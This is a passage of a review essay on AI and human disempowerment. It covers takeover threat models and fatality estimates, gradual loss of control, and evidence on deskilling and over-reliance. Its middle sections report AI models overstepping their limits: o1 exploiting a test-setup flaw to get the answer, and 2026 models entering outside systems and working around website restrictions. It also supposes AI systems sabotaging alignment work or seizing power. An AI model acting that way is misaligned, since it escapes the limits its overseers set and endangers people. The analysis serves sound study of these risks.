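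He concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever, since keeping them alive would be very cheap for so large an economy. Ryan Greenblatt, in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse”*, also doubts that the loss of work would lead to mass starvation or leave every human powerless, but he finds it quite plausible that a small group would end up with most of the power.

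## Who would be in charge if AI did the work?

If a small group ended up with most of the power, as Greenblatt thinks plausible, some people would still be in charge. The fourth premise of the case for passive dependence is only that the people whom machines support don't direct those machines, which could be true with or without human rulers. Who would be in charge depends largely on how far AI systems do what somebody wants. They might carry out people's wishes faithfully, or they might end up under nobody's control. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about a case in between, in which each system follows its instructions but people still lose control of the economy and the state.

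### If AI does what people want

Kulveit and colleagues describe a government whose politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elections continue, but voters and ministers decide less and less. Responding to this scenario, Davidson sees nothing wrong with it, provided the AI is well aligned with the people it advises. He writes that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. He compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old, and thinks refusing to hand them to AI could be a grave mistake.

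Delegation can increase control. Someone who hires a good lawyer makes fewer decisions about the case but is more likely to get the result they want. Greenblatt thinks AI can safely make the decisions as long as people choose how to spend the profits. On this view, even people who depend completely on AI are still in charge if they can change its aim and get the truthful reports they need to judge when to change it.

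Saying that "people" would be in charge leaves open which people. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants gives nobody else any influence. Davidson suggests that everyone should have an AI that represents their political interests, which would help citizens follow what a machine-run government was doing. He accepts that without something like this, power could pass to a fairly small number of owners, executives and officials.

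### How well does AI follow instructions now?

AI systems can complete tasks in ways nobody intended, as OpenAI's o1 model did in a 2024 test. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network and found that another setup mistake let it control the software running the tests. It then started a fresh copy of the program with a command that printed the text. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* traces this behaviour to the model's training. OpenAI had rewarded chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, and the model had learned to notice errors, back up and try other approaches. Those habits help it solve hard problems, and they work just as well for finding methods its designers would have forbidden.

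The incidents of 2026 were similar, but the targets were real. Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had entered outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic said its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on. Anthropic called this reckless but found no attempt to hide it in those cases. It later reported that its models had also worked around restrictions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for its internal tests.

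The incidents show that the companies can't yet rely on a model to stay within limits that any sensible employee would recognise, even while it works hard at the task they gave it. They don't show that AI is beyond human control, because people could still stop these models, and did. Tests that ask a model to break into things are also a poor guide to how it behaves in an office.

Today's AI is therefore partly aligned with its developers, and Davidson doubts that it will stay only partly aligned. He imagines millions of AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, working for years on how to align AI. If they are aligned well enough to make real progress, their successors will be better aligned and make even more progress. Otherwise the work stalls, perhaps because some of them sabotage it. He also allows for a milder failure, in which AI systems neither help much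 nor get in the way, and alignment remains partial.

### Would AI keep people it didn't answer to?

If AI systems held all the power and, unlike Butler's machines, did not need people, they would keep people only if they had some other reason to.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them even without hostility. Harvesting plants and animals for energy would be worthwhile as long as it yielded more than it used. If the AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. The AI would also have a reason to kill people who had built one superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, because they might build a rival. Some horses outlived their economic use because some people like horses, but Soares thinks giving an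 AI even that much concern for people is almost as hard as aligning it fully.

A common reply is that space is so large that AI could easily leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky works out what this would cost. The Earth catches a fraction of the sun's light equal to

R² ÷ 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where R is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the sun. An AI that left a gap in its collectors for the Earth would give up about one part in two billion of its energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. A low price is no reason to buy something one doesn't want.

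People can't count on comparative advantage either. Yudkowsky points out that the principle assumes both trading partners go on existing. It doesn't imply that an AI would gain more by trading with people than by taking the land and sunlight they depend on. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people there, but often took their land instead.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under Soares's essay that total indifference to people is possible but not very likely. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and thinks that even a faint preference for sparing people would outweigh so small a gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. Elsewhere,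 Christiano argues that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, show some concern for weaker creatures. AI systems learn by imitating people, and companies reward them for treating people well, so he sees no good reason to expect far less concern from them.

Even so, Christiano thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people. If several AI systems were at war, one that slowed down to spare people might lose. An AI that was only slightly stronger than humanity might also kill people to win.

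In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt considers whether people would survive if AI systems acting egregiously against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. Building industry as fast as possible could boil the oceans or destroy the biosphere, but he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay it by less than a month. He puts the chance that the AI would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive at 85 per cent. In about a fifth of those cases, the motivation wouldn't be enough because the AI was in a hurry, faced rivals or never got round to it. This leaves a roughly 70 per cent chance that the AI would keep people alive during the industrial expansion.

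He then allows for AI systems with stronger concern for people, or with no interest in rapid growth, and arrives at a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. Other causes, such as the violence of the takeover, raise the chance of extinction to about 25 per cent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

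or about half of everyone alive. Greenblatt describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One reader who accepted most of the reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 or 15 per cent, which would make extinction much more likely.

Slight concern for people could also protect them less than Christiano and Greenblatt suppose. An AI might count each human death as a loss of 1 point and each star it acquires as a gain of 1,000. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the number of galaxies within reach at about 4 billion. With 100 billion stars in each, they are worth 4 × 10²³ points. Killing 8 billion people would lose the AI 8 × 10⁹ points, but if sparing them delayed it enough to lose even a trillionth of the stars, it would lose 4 × 10¹¹, or 50 times as much. It would therefore kill them despite its concern.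 It would spare them only if each extra star counted for less than the one before, or if its goals reserved a fixed share of resources for people. Human goals often work like that, but nobody knows whether an AI's would.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They think an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way. An AI that valued "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for everyone's destruction. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might keep people but edit them to suit its other preferences, as conservationists might remove agonising parasites from nature if they could. They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, because they expect AI to kill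 everyone first.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* comes closest to predicting passive dependence. In its account, people probably survive, live well on a tiny share of the universe's resources and never regain power. It argues that farm animals suffer because people use them to produce something, whereas a superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to treat them badly. AI trained on human writing might also care about people roughly as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, if sparing it took few resources and carried no risk. A superintelligence that decided to keep people could easily look after them well.

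One reader called this a very fragile equilibrium. If AI systems valued people slightly less, they would use the resources for something else and people would die out, and if they valued people slightly more, human opinions would influence their decisions and people would regain some power. One reply on the essay's behalf is that the range of values between these outcomes is wide when keeping people alive takes almost no resources, but much can go wrong first. Greenblatt gives humanity a 75 per cent chance of surviving a takeover in some form, but he counts people in shelters on a ruined Earth among the survivors, so the chance that most people live comfortably afterwards must be lower. On balance, Christiano argues more convincingly that extinction is not nearly certain, while Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to doubt that survivors would have a life they'd choose.

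### How people could lose control of AI that obeys

A takeover needs AI systems that defy the people who made them. The argument that Kulveit and colleagues published in 2025 doesn't, and it consists of six claims:

1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments, which satisfy human wants fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
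3. As the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them fail together, people become disempowered, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

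The most original part is the second claim's distinction between explicit and implicit control. Explicit control is people deliberately steering a system. Implicit control is the influence they have because the system needs them, whether or not they try to use it. As Duvenaud told Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." For example, a government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse, perhaps because they have relatives in it. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, but it works even in dictatorships.

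| System | Explicit control | Implicit control | How AI could weaken both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People choose what to buy, boycott companies and go on strike | Firms need workers, whose wages then pay for much of what firms sell | Machines do the work, and workers have less to spend or withhold |
| State | People vote, protest and give evidence to public consultations | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Machines supply the revenue, the administration and the force |
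| Culture | People teach, criticise and moderate | Ideas need human hosts, so those that ruin their hosts tend to die out | AI systems create ideas and pass them on to each other |

Explicit control, such as voting or striking, often depends on implicit control. A vote counts for more when people would refuse to cooperate with a government that ignored it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz thinks Kulveit and colleagues should have put even more weight on people's ability to rebel, which constrains dictators but would gradually disappear as machines replaced human soldiers.

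The importance of implicit control is hard to test because no society has ever run without human participation. Kulveit and colleagues say people overlook its importance for the same reason. Implicit control alone guarantees little, since states that needed their people have still enslaved and starved many of them. But a system that needs people will fail if it treats them too badly as a whole, and full automation would remove that limit.

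Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that has people check every decision will lose to one that lets AI decide, because the AI works faster and on a scale nobody can follow. Governments face the same pressure from other governments. As firms and students begin to expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in that skill, which makes the handover more likely.

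The economy, the state and culture can keep each other in check, as when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. But their influence on each other can also do harm. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking, and an industry that profits from replacing people could do the same on a larger scale.

A remedy in one system can also put more strain on another. If wages disappear and the state supports everyone, the economy no longer has to be aligned with people's wants, but the state does, and it gains economic leverage over its citizens. If the state then protects people from manipulative AI content, officials gain power over what citizens read and hear. Giving voters more power over the state would help limit this, but any influence the content had already had on voters' opinions would then affect the state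 more.

Davidson asked why the three systems, which start out good, wouldn't keep each other good. People with money could demand AI that serves them well, and voters could keep the laws that protect their money. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* agreed that culture and the economy are closely linked but saw no reason why that link should favour people. Neither showed whether it would. Links between systems can amplify changes for better or worse, so the fifth claim explains only how disempowerment could spread, and the argument relies on competition to explain why it would begin.

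Mowshowitz therefore wants to add a seventh claim, that AI systems will increasingly run without direct control by an owner, because owners who supervise theirs closely will lose to owners who don't. The economist Tyler Cowen had assumed in his response to the paper that people would own and so control every AI, and that any danger must come from AI systems coordinating against them. Mowshowitz answers that people can lose control without AI systems revolting, colluding or even misunderstanding an instruction. An owner who tells an AI to make as much money as possible and never checks on it again has given up control, even though the AI is still doing what it was told.

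### Would anyone see it coming?

Davidson can imagine everyone losing power in a world that had solved the technical problem of alignment. He guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Only a few countries and companies are at the forefront of AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them, so only a small group would need to coordinate. He doesn't see why those people would compete so fiercely that they lost everything, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them.

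Greenblatt's argument relies less on coordination. He expects people who run organisations to ask AI systems what will happen under various arrangements, and to reject any that would leave them powerless. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their positions, and would have AI representatives to look after their interests. If an organisation did slip out of human control, others would notice and could take it to court. He thinks powerful people will quite likely deceive everyone else, but he doesn't believe their own organisations will deceive them before they think to ask for advice.

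Kulveit thinks both of them overestimate how much control leaders have even now. Chief executives and prime ministers mostly do what keeps the company growing or the state strong, and get money and status in return. He argues that AI systems inside an institution will be aligned with the institution, and that the person nominally in charge will serve it more than direct it. The US government's AI systems, for example, might serve the president personally. That would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. Or the systems might serve the government as an institution. Then no particular person would direct them, and officials would approve whatever they produced.

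Davidson replied with two questions. If the systems began to push office-holders aside, why wouldn't the office-holders notice and change the systems' goals? And if the systems really served the state, why wouldn't they pursue its formal goals, such as protecting its people? The second question is harder for Kulveit to answer, because most constitutions commit the state to serving its citizens. Kulveit's best answer would be that institutions already depart from their stated purposes when that helps them survive, and that an AI trained on what an institution rewards would learn to do the same, even if it also learned the stated purposes.

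Honest advice might not be enough either. Kulveit imagines an AI adviser that politely confirms that its user is losing power and that the government needs massive reform. It then says it can't help the user destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and government-aligned systems are monitoring it, and offers mental health advice instead. Duvenaud similarly told Wiblin that he expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves and to deny citizens any AI that could organise a coup or an effective protest. This is a serious problem for Davidson's proposal to give everyone a political representative, but less of a problem for his claim about leaders, who would have the best models.

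Another defender of the argument imagines two competing teams, each made up of people and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same order but adds that its people must stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. The defender predicts that this will be team A and that no human will control it.

Greenblatt thinks team B should instead tell its AI to make the people in the team as powerful as possible. The AI could then do everything that team A's does, keep its people alive with a trivial share of its resources, and let them decide at the end what to do with everything it had gained. Team B would lose almost nothing, as long as its AI was actually aligned with it.

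If team B still had to solve alignment, it would pay a price. Suppose that its head start is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and that it spends one month on safety, which has a 50 per cent chance of working. It wins the race only if it began more than a month ahead, so the chance that its people win and keep control is

(2 ÷ 6) × ½ = 1/6

compared with one in two if alignment needed no extra work. That threefold drop is large, but Greenblatt says the cause is misaligned AI built in a hurry, and he expects the price to be paid only once. His critic expects people to go on trading safety for speed, because checking that an AI is aligned would stay expensive even after someone had learned how to align it.

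The contest shows that people can stay in charge in two ways. They can approve each decision, but this is slow, and competition will probably put an end to it. They can also set the aim and collect the results, which takes almost no time, so competition gives little reason to abolish it. Kulveit and colleagues make a strong case that the first kind of control will disappear. Their case that the second will disappear is weaker, because it needs owners and rulers who either don't notice they are losing control or choose to give it up.

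A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that someone could knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Davidson wrote the strongest version he could of the paper's argument. In it, companies know how to make truthful AI but stop selling AI that is truthful about awkward topics, because customers prefer flattery and honest answers make the companies look bad. Eventually the companies' own leaders believe the flattering answers. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still didn't think the risk was large.

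It isn't obvious how much control ordinary people have now, and therefore how much they could lose. One critic pointed out that a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably get a particular company to switch off a data centre today, since the law protects the company. Another participant answered that a large enough majority could if they cared enough, by electing legislators who would pass a law. People therefore have power that they seldom use, and it could shrink for years before anyone tried to use it and failed.

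Davidson and Greenblatt have the stronger case on the question they chose, whether everyone would lose power. But a few dozen well-advised leaders could keep control while eight billion people lost it, and those people would still be passive dependants if their rulers provided for them. Greenblatt makes much the same point about jobs, and doesn't think his argument should reassure the typical person.

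### What happened to the kings

Kulveit compares nominal rulers, as well as nominal owners, to the British king. Duvenaud also uses this example and asks how kings who owned everything became figureheads with a very small share of the wealth.

One critic replied that kings didn't lose their power gradually or quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded. His son regained the throne on stricter terms. James II also defied Parliament, and lost the throne to a successor who gave up most of the remaining royal powers. The American colonies then fought their way out of British rule, and the French executed Louis XVI. After that, British kings yielded to Parliament without a fight. The critic concluded that the parallel would be AI systems seizing some countries by force while the rest surrendered, which is an ordinary AI takeover.

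This objection is right about how kings lost power. The people who took it had armies and interests of their own, whereas Kulveit's argument is meant to apply to AI that threatens nobody. The example is therefore poor evidence that people would gradually lose control without a fight, but it does show that someone can keep a title, a palace and a comfortable income for centuries after losing it.

Another reader doubted that medieval kings had so much power in the first place. In this reader's view, kings kept their thrones only while the great landowners tolerated them, and they were useful because a royal court could settle disputes between lords without much bloodshed. This partly supports Kulveit, as it is another case of formal power exceeding real power, but it also means that kings had less power to lose than the story suggests.

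The critic who objected to the analogy thought one part of the history fits it better. Many of the best writers in eighteenth-century France were commoners, and the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire even though he was hostile to its privileges. Some aristocrats were sincerely persuaded and gave up powers before anyone forced them to. AI systems that wrote most of what people read might likewise persuade them to hand over control. But the court put up with Voltaire partly because no royalist was as witty, whereas AI would make wit plentiful. The critic suggests that people who wanted to keep control might need to fund only 1 per cent of the AI systems producing content for their content to be about as entertaining as the rest.

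## Do people lose abilities when machines do the work?

People who leave everyday decisions to AI can stay in charge if they choose its aims and can tell when its reports are wrong. That takes knowledge. Part of the fifth premise of the case for passive dependence is that people will lose it once machines do the work.

A doctor who lets AI search every scan may get worse at searching, because skills fade without practice. A student who always trains with the AI switched on may never get good at it. Both are forms of deskilling. Over-reliance is a separate problem, in which people could still catch the machine's mistakes but have stopped looking for them.

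Over generations, it matters most whether students learn the skill. Experts whose skill has faded can practise again, and they usually remember enough to teach. After a bad accident, people can quickly stop over-relying on machines, as long as somebody still knows how to check the machines' work. But suppose careers in a profession last 40 years and a fortieth of its members retire each year. If newcomers stopped learning a skill today, half of the profession would lack it after 20 years and all of it after 40, even if no existing member forgot anything.

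### Do experienced people get worse?

The best-known evidence that people lose abilities when machines do the work comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four centres who pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres installed AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, which came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the installation with those done without it in the three months after.

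The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the installation, compared with 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The 19 doctors were specialists with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

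The patients also changed, however. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop. But they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were more rushed.

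In the study's later period, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the patients they examined with AI, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Either the doctors had got so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these are too rare for the study to detect a modest difference.

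Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial that was better designed to answer this question. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) planned from the start to follow the same 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total.

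The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they used AI, 26.7 per cent while they used it and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after they stopped using AI was no better than their rate before they started. AI had helped them while they used it, but it had not measurably improved their own skills or made them worse.

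This doesn't rule out a small loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. A drop as large as the Polish one is just outside the interval, but the comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths. Three of the less experienced doctors also did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase.

Other medical evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring. Experienced doctors may lose some skill after months of using AI, but the better of the two trials found no sign of this.

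### People who are still learning

The evidence about learners is stronger because it includes randomised experiments. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports one such experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised problems, then sat a closed-book exam on similar ones.

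Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Its instructions also contained the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes. In the table, the mark for each version is the average mark of the pupils who had no AI plus the estimated effect of that version.

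| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Books, notes and GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| Books, notes and GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with GPT Base did 48 per cent better in practice than those with only books, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor avoided this harm, but they learned no more than those with only books, despite getting more than twice as many marks in practice.

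The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", which suggests that they did worse in the exam because they had skipped the thinking. Bastani and colleagues also checked whether GPT Base had taught pupils the wrong methods, since it gave the right answer only about half the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered pupils' marks on the practice problem but had no clear effect on their marks for the matching exam problem. Pupils with GPT Base didn't believe they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam.

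The experiment took place in a single school, and each exam came straight after the practice, so it doesn't measure what pupils knew a year later. People can also learn from AI help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, while those who received no help improved by less than 2 per cent. No help is easier to beat than a textbook, but the result is consistent with the Turkish experiment, in which explanations also did no harm.

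Working programmers show a similar pattern. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 of them to write two short programs using Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who'd had the assistant scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the paper reports as a 17 per cent difference, and on average they hadn't finished the programs significantly faster.

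The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the task, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by getting stuck and working out why.

Results varied widely among those who had AI. Four people handed it all the coding, finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may already have been keener learners. The study also lasted about an hour and covered one tool that participants might never use again.

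Liu, Christian and colleagues ran larger experiments, with 1,222 people in total, for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the people were given a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, people who'd had it got 57 per cent right, compared with 74 per cent for the rest.

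Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers chose whom to count. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, along with a few who failed an attention check. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone, but only 6 of the 191 who could copy answers from the chatbot. Liu and colleagues saw the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 new people, whose ability they tested beforehand. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77.

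Most people with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they got 65 per cent right on their own. Those who had asked for hints got 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had the chatbot. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the gap. The people who asked for answers had missed the practice that the others got, rather than forgotten how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. They were also more willing to skip a problem.

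### Does the harm build up?

If using AI for an afternoon means someone gets a little less practice, using it for ten years might leave them unable to do the work, or they might make up the practice elsewhere. Studies that cover years usually can't assign people to use AI or avoid it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. It looks for signs in their practice records that AI was solving the problems for them. Stronger signs went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for elite international contests.

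Those contests don't allow AI, so they probably select people who use it and still learn. The link among ordinary users is harder to interpret, because programmers who were losing interest might have practised less and copied more from AI. Their loss of interest would then explain both their AI use and their slower progress.

Teachers' use of AI could also harm their pupils' learning, whether or not the pupils use it themselves. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, gave randomly chosen teachers at a chain of Turkish schools an AI tool, which most used to prepare lectures, syllabuses and exercises. Their pupils rated the courses as less interesting. FutureEd reports that pupils whose teachers were already weak also did worse in their final exams.

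There is little evidence on whether using AI for longer does more harm. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, finds that AI's effect on students' results didn't differ significantly with how long they used it. This is weak evidence against a harm that grows steadily with use, since a university course is short compared with a career.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this question is hard to answer. AI companies have records of how millions of people use their products, but those records don't show what the same people could do on their own. Experiments can show that, but only for small groups and short periods, so the paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. The experiments do establish that people who get answers from AI learn less from the task than people who work the answers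 out.

### When people stop checking

A machine that is nearly always right gives its supervisors little reason to stay alert. If e is the share of its answers that are wrong, and c is the share of those mistakes that people catch, then

mistakes that get through = e × (1 − c)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and alert supervisors catch 90 per cent of its mistakes. One answer in a hundred is wrong and goes unnoticed. A new version is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but its supervisors have come to trust it, so they catch only 20 per cent of its mistakes. Now 1.6 answers in a hundred are wrong and go unnoticed, even though the machine makes a fifth as many mistakes as before.

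If the machine improved until it was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, people could stop checking it and still be better off than they were at the start. Over-reliance is therefore a problem mainly while machines are good but not yet very good. It remains a problem after that if the rare mistakes are catastrophic, or if the machine has a goal other than giving its supervisors the right answer. OpenAI's o1 model, which found a forbidden way to finish its test, is a small example of the second case.

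Over-reliance may also explain the Polish result. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the doctors who ran the study, was surprised by the drop and suspected that his colleagues had come to rely too much on AI, according to Fortune (2025). Doctors used to a machine pointing things out might look less carefully even when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy with AI. In another, doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI to support them.

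Pilots have had this problem for longer. Bastani and colleagues note that over-reliance on autopilot led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots use it as little as possible, so that they would still be able to fly if it failed. Pilots who follow this advice give up some convenience every day to keep a skill they may need once in a career. An airline under a strict regulator may accept that trade, but a company under competitive pressure might not. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to remove people from decisions.

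People can find it hard to give up AI even when they have agreed to. In an early trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After a sterner warning, about a quarter still did. They were online workers with no lasting need for the skill, so the result is weak evidence of how engineers behave when their own project depends on that skill.

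Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a deeper kind of reliance, in which people let AI shape their beliefs, moral judgements or personal decisions. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) could badly distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. This was the most common severe problem. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer.

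About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of these distortions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message, 50 or 100 times. A few later regretted messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

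These figures count risky conversations, not lost abilities. They probably miss some harm, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may not come back to say so. But they don't suggest that most people who use AI have handed their judgement over to it. Two other findings are more troubling. Among conversations that users had rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why. Users also rated the risky ones higher than average, so a company that trained its AI to please customers might unintentionally make the problem worse.

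Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. As the title indicates, people's sense of becoming more capable affects how they use AI. That would be a good safeguard against losing abilities if the sense were accurate, but the Turkish pupils couldn't tell that they had learned less.

### Which abilities would people need?

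None of these studies comes close to showing a helpless population. Most cover one skill for a few hours or months, and several measure what happens when people suddenly lose access to the AI. Under passive dependence people would still have the AI, so the harm from losing skills would be that they couldn't judge what the machines were doing.

People have given up many skills without becoming helpless. Few can do long sums in their heads or find their way by the stars, but people have learned to do other things instead. Sharma and colleagues argue that sailors who have satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars are less skilled but not disempowered. In their view, the loss would disempower sailors only if they needed the missing skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters or act on that judgement.

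Sailors now depend on satellites, but they can easily check satellite navigation because a wrong position soon fails to match the coastline. People can safely forget how to do a task if they can still recognise a bad result. But a patient can't see that a colonoscopy missed a growth, and a minister can't see from a well-written summary that a budget leaves out a large debt. For work like that, somebody has to know how to do the task, or at least enough to find the fault.

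Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions to test skills that people will need to supervise AI. They expect people to have less need to remember the exact wording of commands as AI writes more code, but supervisors will still have to read the code, understand its design and work out why it fails. Programmers with AI fell furthest behind at working out failures, so in this small study AI interfered most with a skill that supervisors need. The quiz didn't include writing code, which supervisors may need to do less, so it can't show whether AI interfered with that skill even more.

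To keep control of a civilisation, citizens would also need to know what they want, notice when two official accounts contradict each other, and recognise when an adviser's interests differ from their own. No experiment has measured how years of AI use affect these abilities. The nearest evidence is the low rate of severe cases that Sharma and colleagues found, but it comes from people who mostly still had jobs, colleagues and other sources of information.

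Not everyone would need to be able to check the machines. Airline passengers are fairly safe without understanding planes because pilots, engineers and accident investigators understand them. If every important field kept a few thousand people who understood it, everyone else could forget it and still have somebody to warn them. Contests without AI might help maintain such groups, since the Codeforces results suggest that these contests pick out people who keep learning. Everyone else would then depend on a small group of experts as well as on machines, and would have to decide whether to believe those experts without being able to check for themselves.

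AI could also do some of the checking, and it might supervise better than a tired expert because it doesn't get bored or need to practise. But the Center for AI Safety's AI judge overrated GPT-5.5, and researchers discovered this only because human judges had examined the same projects. Someone has to be able to tell when the checking has gone wrong, at least until AI judges are more trustworthy than they are now.

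### Giving up on learning before the machines arrive

Kulveit and colleagues warn that students and firms will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. This could happen before any such AI exists. Training takes money and time now, but its benefits come over many years, so it is worth less to someone who expects the work to disappear.

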